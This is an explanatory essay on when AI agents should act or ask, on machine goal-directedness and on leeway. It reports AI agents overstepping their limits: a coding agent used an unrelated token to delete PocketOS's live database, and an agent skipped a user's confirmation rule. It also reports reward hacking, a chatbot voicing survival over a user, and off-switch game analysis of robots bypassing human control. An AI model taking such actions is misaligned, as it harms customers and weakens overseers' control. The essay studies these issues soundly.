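The rule gives every question the same penalty, whether it is the first of the day or the hundredth. In practice, people tire of questions and stop reading them, as the 97% approval rate in Claude Code suggests, so the questions prevent fewer mistakes. Suppose a user approves half of all unwanted actions by reflex. Asking about an unwanted action then has an average penalty of 11, which is 1 for the question plus half of the 20 for the mistake. With the original values, asking is now better than waiting only above *p* =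 0.55, instead of 0.1, and below that point the machine should drop the idea.

The choice also depends on *p*, which the machine has to estimate. An agent that puts *p* at 0.97 will act. If the true figure is 0.5, acting loses 5 on average, whereas asking would have gained 4. More reasoning does not always improve the estimate. *ProAgentBench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict when people need help, gives the example of someone browsing with several tabs open. When asked for a direct answer, the model correctly predicted that the person needed no help. When asked to reason step by step, it speculated that so many tabs might mean information overload and wrongly concluded that the person needed help. This is only one example, but where false alarms matter, the paper recommends answering without step-by-step reasoning, or taking several answers and using the most common one.

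Horvitz's rule also assumes that the machine knows what its action will do and is uncertain only about what the user wants. But a coding agent that correctly infers that the developer wants a problem solved can still be wrong about what its command will change.

### How well proactive agents choose their moments

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most realistic recent study, gave 15 professional developers an assistant that offered unprompted suggestions for improving their code. They used it on their own work for five days. The assistant made 229 offers, each when a developer had typed an unclear request, had just rejected an AI edit, or had just committed code (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history).

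Developers opened 52% of the offers that came after a commit. They opened 31% of those that came after a rejected edit and dismissed 62%, and one developer compared these later offers to advertising. The difference fits Horvitz's point about attention, since a developer who has just finished something is more willing to review it than one in the middle of a problem. But developers didn't necessarily accept the offers they opened, and only 27% of the participants rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable.

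Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to code from unprompted suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for code they had requested. They think this is because well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. Another possible explanation is that developers ask for help with harder problems. The sample was small, and the number of machines in active use fell from 18 to 8 over the five days.

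*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) reports similar results from an earlier coding assistant. Of 398 unprompted interventions, users took up 53%, ignored or missed 35% and found 12% disruptive. They took up interventions most often after changing several lines (73%) or writing a comment in the code (69%). Even a good cue can mislead the assistant. One participant thought of comments as notes to self and did not expect the assistant to treat them as instructions.

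In both studies, people had largely decided in advance which moments should trigger an offer. Oh and colleagues tested whether agents could judge for themselves. They built ten simulated scenarios, each lasting seven to ten days, in which an agent handled requests, noticed unstated needs and worked around deadlines and limited computing power. Each scenario had three versions of the user, who differed in how far they wanted the agent to go on each task. The researchers ran nine models in 23 combinations of model and harness.

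The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 for finding and doing useful work. It got the timing right 52% of the time, putting urgent work first and deferring work that could wait. It also went exactly as far as the user wanted 52% of the time. Every other model scored below 20% on timing and between 39% and 51% on how far to go. The main tests ran without extended reasoning, and stronger models have come out since. But with more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for useful work rose from 50 to 59 while its trust scores levelled off, so a model that gets better at the work apparently doesn't also get better at judging when to stop and ask.

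Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people to read scenarios and rate the agents in them. In one, a language student tells an agent always to get confirmation before adding a study session to the calendar. The agent asks one day, but two days later it adds a session without asking. The session is correct and clashes with nothing. Across such scenarios, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent overstepped, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting the user's wishes. One group of ratings started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43 after the agent returned to asking.

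The participants were reading about other people's calendars, so they might react differently in real use. They did distinguish between whether the agent did good work and whether it had permission to do it, which the AI judges in the same study largely failed to do. These judges rated Claude Opus 5 at 4.6 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.7 for understandability, and their overall trust ratings followed the quality of the work much more closely than whether the agent had respected the user's limits. A developer who relies on AI judges to test an agent could easily miss its tendency to exceed those limits.

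The participants also cared about timing. They accepted only 27% of correct help that competed with their current work, but 98% of help prepared overnight, even when it needed correcting in the morning. People seem to welcome initiative as long as it takes little of their attention and leaves the decision with them.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and payments. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a *staging environment*, a separate setup for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch.

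The agent looked for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database, which customers were using. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old, so he spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Theo Farrant's Euronews report, *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (2026), put the outage at more than 30 hours. According to Mason Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes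 company's entire database* (2026), Railway then recovered the data from its own disaster backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. The two companies disagree about the token. Crane, who had created it to manage web domains, wrote that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data and no way to limit its access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

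The agent went wrong by working around an obstacle in a task it already had. It did not start a task unprompted or propose a goal, but it added two subgoals: finding a token and deleting a volume. The obstacle was a credential mismatch, which can be a simple fault or a sign that the agent has reached the edge of its authority. The agent treated it like a failed test, as something to get past. Reporting the mismatch to Crane would have taken a few minutes.

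Finding the token was a separate mistake from the deletion. PocketOS had created the token for managing domains, and nobody had authorised the agent to use it for anything else. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), Markus Brinsa writes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been given. That is true only in the sense that the token's permissions allowed the deletion.

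When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and should have asked first. Many reports called this a confession. It fits the known facts, but a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is the true one. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, so the quoted wording did not cover it, although the rule's purpose obviously did.

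If the explanation is right, the agent was mainly wrong about what the deletion would do, which Horvitz's rule takes as known. Crane presumably did want the mismatch fixed. An agent that believes it is deleting disposable test data will put the harm from a mistake at perhaps 2, and the rule then allows it to act whenever *p* is above 0.5. Given the true harm, the rule would have required it to ask. The rule also omits the option of finding out more without bothering anyone, which the agent could have done by checking whether the production system used the same volume.

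In Chu-Carroll and Brown's terms, the agent took over the task without taking over the conversation, so Crane had no chance to object. Crane proposes that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. In September 2026, Sead Fadilpašić reported a later, similar case in *'I broke something'*, in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

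Railway chose a different remedy. Its dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a command sent directly to its servers, as the agent's was, took effect immediately. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, describes another customer who lost a volume the same way on 13 April. Railway has now extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands. The delay makes an agent's mistakes much less harmful without improving its judgement, so the agent can reasonably do more without asking. But someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours, and the people waiting for their cars that Saturday would still have needed their bookings sooner.

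## Goal-directedness: what it takes for a machine to have a goal

People would ordinarily say that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to fix a credential mismatch. Whether a machine can literally try to do something matters to the worry about machines going rogue, because a machine with a goal looks for another way to reach it when something gets in the way, whereas a machine that merely malfunctions usually stops or repeats itself. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a machine's tendency to bring about a certain outcome explains what it does.

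This is a claim about behaviour and its causes, so it doesn't require the machine to feel anything. According to *functionalism*, a long-standing view in philosophy of mind, a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what causes it and what it causes. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) applies this to self-preservation, holding that an AI system values its survival if its internal states lead it to act in ways that depend on its continuing to exist as it is, whether or not it feels any fear of death. Sekatskaya also predicts that present methods of control will end in an AI takeover, but the definition doesn't depend on that prediction. Many opponents of functionalism argue that it leaves out conscious experience, but this objection matters less for predicting what a machine will do.

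### Prediction, causes and internal states

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing a goal to a machine when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. We can sometimes predict a machine's behaviour from its physics, or from what its makers designed it to do. Otherwise we can take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the machine as having beliefs and desires, working out what it should do given those, and predicting that it will do it. For example, nobody could work out the checkout agent's next command from the billions of numbers in its model, but we can predict fairly safely that it will look for the code that computes the total, and that it will search elsewhere if the code isn't in the usual folder.

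This standard is easy to meet. Views of this kind allow very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, as *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) points out, and Dennett was willing to attribute them to a thermostat.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter, causal account, defining agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a house so that the thermostat's "on" signal starts the air conditioning. On a cold day, an ordinary thermostat will keep sending the signal while the house gets colder, so it doesn't meet the definition. In the checkout example, suppose the shop has moved its price calculation to a new file but left the old one in place. The checkout agent edits the old file and sees the same software test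 fail again. If it then looks for the code that affects the total, it meets the definition.

Psychologists use a similar idea to distinguish goals from habits. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, behaviour is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and if the outcome is desirable at the time. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the standard experiments, in which an animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then either provide the food regardless of what the animal does, or let it eat until it is full. An animal that presses to get the food should now press less. But *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* reports that heavily trained rats keep pressing as much as before, which suggests that pressing has become a habit.

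Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that the devaluation test can make goal-directed actions look like habits if the experimenters fail to make the outcome less valuable. A coding agent that keeps running tests after the developer has said they no longer matter could be misread in the same way. It may be repeating a habit from training, or a standing instruction may still give it a reason to run them.

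Other accounts also require something inside the machine to represent the goal. In principle, an enormous table listing the right move for every situation could pass any test of behaviour without containing anything that represented the goal. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. But a model may represent a goal without pursuing it, so we also need evidence that the representation guides what it does.

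The causal test and the internal one may be linked. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes an experiment in which a simulated doctor changed its treatments as the researchers changed which diseases patients had. From the changes in treatment alone, the researchers could recover how the diseases were related, even when the doctor's choices were some way from ideal. So a machine that adapts well enough seems to need something equivalent to a model of causes, although we can't tell from such a model alone what the machine is aiming at.

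### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea by measuring how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we assume that it pursues a particular goal than if we assume that it chooses at random.

In one example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. If it chooses at random, it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.5. If it wants the cheese, it should go towards it more often, though it may make mistakes. The method therefore covers every level of competence, from random to perfect, and uses the one that best predicts the mouse's behaviour. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, the best prediction also gives that move probability *p*.

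The score is the average improvement in the logarithm of the predicted probability. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the *bit*:

score = *p* log₂(*p*/0.5) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/0.5)

- If the mouse chooses the cheese 50% of the time, both logarithms are 0 and so is the score.
- At 80%, the score is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28 bits.
- At 100%, the second term disappears and the score is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

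MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they give the last two scores as 0.19 and 0.69. The 80% mouse gets much less than 80% of the maximum because a mouse moving at random would often make the same moves.

For larger problems, they assume that a partly competent agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is how well the option serves the goal in the long run. The number *β* measures competence. At 0 the choice is random, and as *β* grows the agent chooses the best option more reliably. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so ten choices between two options allow up to 10 bits. A high score may therefore reflect a lot of evidence for a goal rather than unusual determination in pursuing it.

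A score is always relative to a proposed goal. For example, a mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese but 1 bit for the goal of being on the left. If the experimenters had always put the cheese on the left, the mouse would score 1 bit for both goals, and watching it for longer would not distinguish between them.

When nobody knows a system's goal, researchers can search a set of possible goals for the one with the highest score, but the result depends on which goals are in the set. If the set includes goals about the system's own actions, any predictable system can get the maximum score. A chatbot, for example, would count as perfectly directed at producing the exact text it produces. The score may instead be misleadingly low if the set omits the goal the system is actually pursuing.

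When a goal is easy to reach, an agent's behavior also gives little evidence that it has that goal. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid to reach a target area, and enlarged the area in steps. The agent always behaved optimally, but its goal-directedness score for reaching the target fell as the target grew, because more ways of moving would have reached it.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their main objections is that we can describe a goal at different levels of detail. A mouse in a maze may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its path fits all three descriptions. They add that the calculations become intractable when several agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from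 it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

No set of observations can rule out every alternative description. But experimenters can still separate two descriptions whenever they can arrange a situation in which the predictions differ, for example by feeding the mouse first. An assessor may want to know whether a coding agent is trying to make the checkout correct or to make the tests pass. Either goal would lead to the same edits until the agent has an opportunity to change the tests, so the assessor needs to give it that opportunity.

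### Whether models use the abilities they have

MacDermott's measure doesn't separate effort from ability. Suppose one mouse does its best but finds the cheese only 80% of the time because it has a poor sense of smell. It scores 0.28 bits, the same as a mouse with a perfect sense of smell that finds the cheese 80% of the time because it sometimes doesn't try.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a model's performance with the best it could do given its abilities:

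goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

The mouse with the poor nose scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. The one with the perfect nose scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues tested language models in a simulated world of three to five blocks. There were four tasks:

- **Gathering information.** The model builds the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy.
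- **Thinking.** The model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Planning and building.** The model must also build the two towers, although a fifth of its actions change at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it.
- **Everything together.** The model measures the blocks, plans the two towers and builds them.

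To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers tested each step separately. For instance, they measured how accurately the model judged a block's height when that was its only task, then simulated the tower it would have built with equally accurate estimates.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially in gathering information. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when that was the whole job, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to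 plan them, so its score was lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. They also ranked similarly in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower, which suggests that the score captures something fairly general about each model. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well short of what it could have achieved.

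The method assumes that a model tries harder at a short exercise than at a long task, which may not always be true. Everitt and colleagues also tested only for the goal given in the instructions. A model may stop taking measurements because its training rewarded short answers, in which case it is serving a different goal. The models tested are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the simulated world's responses.

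The most thorough successor, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looks inside the model as well as at its behaviour. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way through grids to a goal square. They trained *probes*, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to reconstruct the map it was using. The reconstructed maps were right for about 70% of squares and usually placed the goal within a square or two of its true position.

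On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on its own reconstructed map. Many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were. It is less clear whether the map guides the moves. Changing the model's internal activity one layer at a time had no effect on its behaviour, which changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once.

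*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) uses a simpler sign of goal-directedness: whether a model mentions the final objective in its written plans. In the board game Risk, Gemini did so in 58.5% of its plans, while Claude, Kimi and GPT-5.1 each did so in about 3% or less. The average gain was 5.2 territories on turns with such a mention and 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini mentioned the objective more often as it approached victory, when territory may be easier to win. A plan can also serve an objective without naming it.

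The software around a model, called its harness, also affects how it pursues goals. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), two models negotiated better prices and obtained larger donations when they conversed through tool calls than when they chatted in the usual way. A test of a model in one harness may therefore poorly predict how it pursues goals in another.

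### Where a machine's goals come from

| Kind of goal | Where it comes from | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | A person's request | Correct the total at checkout |
| Instrumental | The need to achieve another goal | Get access to the live server |
| Trained-in | The model's training | Avoid helping with fraud, whatever the task |
| Taken over | Another agent's output | Speed up the search page because a reviewing agent suggested it |

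An instrumental goal should disappear when it stops being useful. An agent searching for a password should stop once the developer gives it one that works. Arghal and colleagues tested a model in a similar way. When a locked door stood between the model and the goal square, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. On grids with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key lying on one of them 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. Most of its behaviour with the locked door fits an instrumental goal, but it also seems to have been somewhat drawn to the key when the key was useless.

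Behaviour alone may not show whether a goal is instrumental. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate step, it will appear at least as directed toward the step as toward the outcome. For example, an agent that can publish a repair only through the live server will appear at least as directed toward reaching the server as toward publishing the repair. Some steps, such as gaining resources, are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*.

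Trained-in goals are harder to spot because nobody states them in the session. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an article from Anthropic, describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message from a user about to flip a coin. Heads meant the model would get a simple probability problem, and tails meant it would have to plan the poisoning of a city's water. The model only had to continue the user's message, but it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, it generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Before its training as an assistant, the same model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability.

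An agent can also adopt a goal from another agent. A language model receives its principal's request and another agent's comments as text in the same record, so it may treat a comment as an instruction. The developer who wrote the original request may not know that the agent is now working on something else. In one of the incidents of 2026, goals passed between OpenAI's agents.

### The objection that models only play roles

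*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that it is a mistake to say a chatbot literally has goals. A language model continues text, so a chatbot plays whatever character fits the conversation so far. The paper describes this as "role-play all the way down". In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. Its training text included many people who want to live and many fictional AI systems that fight to survive, so it could make the remark without any actual desire to survive.

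They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may not choose an object at all and simply give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Its apparent goals could be equally unsettled.

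*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a similar objection to research on AI scheming, since a prompt can give the same model many identities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and found it unclear whether the deception in staged tests was goal-directed or just pattern matching in response to artificial prompts. The model's tendency to favor useless keys suggests a related objection, that some apparent goals are only habits.

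Shanahan and colleagues themselves argue that if an agent can send email or use a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences, and someone who loses money to it will not care that it was playing a part. An agent that role-plays a wish to survive could do as much harm as one that really has that wish.

Their argument also concerns models that have not yet been trained to be assistants, and they leave open how well it applies after that training. Marks and colleagues think the training mostly refines a single character, the Assistant, and that we can sensibly talk about the character's goals even if the underlying model has none. They are unsure whether the model also has goals of its own. The coin experiment is evidence against the view that a trained model merely predicts text, because the Assistant's preferences affected words in the user's part of the conversation. But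 those preferences may have carried over from the character into other text.

The character can also change. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the model Llama 3.3 70B could still say it was a language model when prompted to play a human professional. After researchers altered its internal activity to push it away from the Assistant character, it denied being a language model.

Agents with tools are easier to test for goals than chatbots. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a chatbot contradicts itself, we have little reason to believe one statement over the other, whereas a coding agent's actions may show which to believe. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot playing twenty questions could commit to an object by writing it down, and a coding agent's record usually contains the goal from the start. An assessor can also restart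 the agent many times from the same point and see whether it works towards the same result each time.

A role that lasts an afternoon is stable enough to explain how an agent repairs a checkout, or deletes a database while doing so. The more serious worry is a machine that protects a goal for weeks, against the wishes of the people in charge. The goal would have to survive new prompts and sessions, and tests with blocks and grids provide almost no evidence about whether goals do.

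### Goals without autonomy

Suppose the shop moves its sales records to a new server, but the program that totals them every night keeps reading the old one and reports sales of zero. Nobody approves the program's work, so it has considerable autonomy, but it fails the causal test because it keeps doing the same thing when that no longer produces the right total.

Now suppose the shop gives the job to an agent that needs approval for every command. The agent gets a total of zero, asks to check whether the shop was open that day, and then asks to search for the missing records. It has very little autonomy, but the goal of finding the correct total explains each of its requests.

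## Leeway: why room to choose lets a machine depart from what was meant

An agent that needs approval for every command can do little that a person has not seen first. Most agents have more *leeway*, the range of actions an agent may choose among without asking. People grant leeway because nobody can spell out every detail of a job. If repairing the shop's checkout involves ten choices between two options each, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible repairs. The request to fix the wrong total rules out only some of them, so the agent has to choose among the rest. An action that the agent's principal did not intend is called a *divergence*.

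### Where divergence comes from

The most common reason a machine departs from what was meant is an incomplete instruction. For example, a developer's request may not say whether a discount applies before or after sales tax. The agent picks the option the shop's accountant didn't need, and nobody notices until the tax return is due.

A machine can also depart from what was meant when its reward is a measurable stand-in for the real aim. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing game and learned to spin the boat in circles to collect them instead of racing. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes similar shortcuts in language models, such as copying text to do better on an automatic measure, or altering a score that the model could access. In some cases, the model's normal performance score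 stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common, so that score did not reveal the problem.

A sound instruction can become harmful when circumstances change. Suppose the developer tells the agent to restart the payment service whenever it slows down. This works until a holiday sale, when the service is slow because hundreds of customers are paying at once, and every restart loses their orders.

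A machine may also have the right aim but misread the evidence. An uncrewed aircraft might mistake a flock of birds for another aircraft and leave its sector to follow them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database seems to have made this kind of error when it guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

The last source is an aim the machine acquired in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe two well-known examples in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A game-playing program earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A program that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture. Both did well in training, where the wrong aim and the right one led to the same results.

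The remedy depends on why the machine departed from what was meant. Clearer wording helps when the instruction was incomplete, and a quick check of the facts helps when the machine misread the evidence. Neither does much about an aim acquired in training, because the developer may not know that the machine has it.

### Why literal obedience diverges too

One response is to take the leeway away and have machines do exactly what people tell them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that this would be unsafe. As Uuk and colleagues summarise the argument, Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control over an AI system, which differ in how far the system interprets what people say. Suppose a developer types "Shut down the server" while customers are paying:

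| Kind of control | What the system follows | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The literal order | Shut down at once, so the payments fail |
| Implicit | The order, read with common sense | Let the current payments finish, then shut down |
| Intention-based | What the person probably wants | Infer that the developer wants to install an update, and install it without closing the shop |
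| Delegated | What it believes people would approve of, with no order needed | Move the shop to a better server before anyone mentions the old one |

Under explicit control, the agent obeys perfectly and still does something the developer did not want. Some orders are also impossible to follow literally, such as Yampolskiy's example "Disobey me", which a system can obey only by disobeying.

More interpretation prevents these failures but allows others. If the developer wanted the server off because an intruder was copying customer data, the agent that installs an update leaves the intruder connected, and the agent that waits for payments to finish gives the intruder a few more minutes. Only the agent that follows the order literally does the right thing. Yampolskiy concludes that developers must trade safety against control in the middle two cases, and that full delegation gives up control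 altogether.

Uuk and colleagues add that people cannot fully control a system with any autonomy, because they cannot reliably control actions they cannot predict. This is true of individual actions, but people can often limit what those actions affect, for example by running an agent in a sandbox.

### The off-switch game

People need to be able to stop a machine when it interprets its orders badly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would have a reason to let them. In the game, a robot's purpose is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. When considering an action, the robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch; announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off; or switch itself off.

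Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, and that being switched off is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the action is good, the options have these expected values:

- Act at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
- Wait for the person: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Switch itself off: 0

Waiting is best because the person allows the action only when it is good, so the robot keeps the gain and avoids the loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person judges perfectly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot has any doubt about whether the action is good or bad. Horvitz's rule also compares acting with asking, but it doesn't consider a machine that could stop the person from intervening.

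People make mistakes, however. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 30 × *e* = 8 − 14*e*

Waiting is worth more than 2, the value of acting at once, as long as *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43. When *e* is 0.5, the person's decision is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth only 1. The robot's reason to wait depends entirely on the information in the person's decision.

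Overconfidence makes the robot much less tolerant of the person's mistakes. Suppose it wrongly puts the probability of the good outcome at 0.99. It calculates that acting is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.2*e*, so it stops waiting once the person's error rate, *e*, is above about 0.03. If the person errs 10% of the time, the robot acts at once and gets 2 on average, whereas waiting would have averaged 6.6. A robot that is certain of the outcome has reason to wait only for a person who never makes mistakes.

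Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The person allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means worse judgement. With *β* = 10, the person blocks the +10 action 27% of the time but allows the −30 action only 5% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.6. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this formula unrealistic too, along with the assumption that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. It solves the game for any pattern of belief and error and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

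A machine can be right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

Making machines very uncertain about what people want might keep them correctable, but a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes worse choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from. Their analysis is also limited because the robot in their game can learn about the person's wishes only from the off switch. If it could learn about them in other ways, it might have a reason to disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for itself.

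The game also shows why a machine that waits for approval may be no safer than one that doesn't. A person who approves everything by reflex allows the bad action as well as the good one, so waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, so they may be close to this case.

### When disobedience helps

A robot that learns what a person wants may eventually be able to recognise the person's mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from past orders, then does whatever best satisfies them.

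Suppose a shop manager has an agent that orders stock, and the manager has always chosen the cheapest supplier that can deliver within a week. One day the manager picks a more expensive supplier that takes a month. An obedient agent places the order, but an agent that has learned the pattern can infer that the manager clicked on the wrong line and choose the usual supplier instead.

Milli and colleagues define the *autonomy advantage* as how much more value, on average, a robot achieves than it would by following the order. The advantage is zero whenever the robot obeys, so a robot can gain one only by sometimes disobeying. They prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it should always obey only if the person never makes mistakes. Someone who makes more mistakes has more to gain from a disobedient robot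 in the long run, but the robot takes longer to learn that person's preferences because the orders are less reliable evidence.

All this depends on the agent's model of the person. Suppose the manager chose the slow supplier because it has a safety certificate, but the agent's model includes only price and speed, with cheaper and faster always better. No preferences in that model could explain the order, so the agent treats it as a mistake. It would treat a hundred such orders the same way, because its model cannot represent the manager's concern for safety.

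Milli and colleagues simulated robots with ten possible actions and ten features that a person might care about. Robots whose models left out some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than robots that always obeyed. If designers are unsure what people care about, it is therefore safer to include too many features than too few.

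How a robot learns a person's preferences also affects how likely it is to obey. A robot can assume whichever preferences make the person's orders most likely, ignoring its earlier beliefs. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot is at least as likely to follow the first order as any other robot that infers preferences. It also acts the same way if it misjudges how often the person makes mistakes, while the theoretically best robot may act differently.

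This gives a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, and for each order it works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. A robot with a good model would almost always have obeyed. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check recovered much of what robots with missing features had lost, without making the other robots do worse.

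The simulations assume that people know their own preferences and make random mistakes, but real mistakes often follow a pattern. A manager who always underestimates delivery times will give orders that mislead the agent in the same direction. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

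### Small risks over many steps

The off-switch game involves a single decision, but small risks of divergence accumulate over a long job. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of diverging at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one divergence in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the risk per step could be at most about 1 in 100,000.

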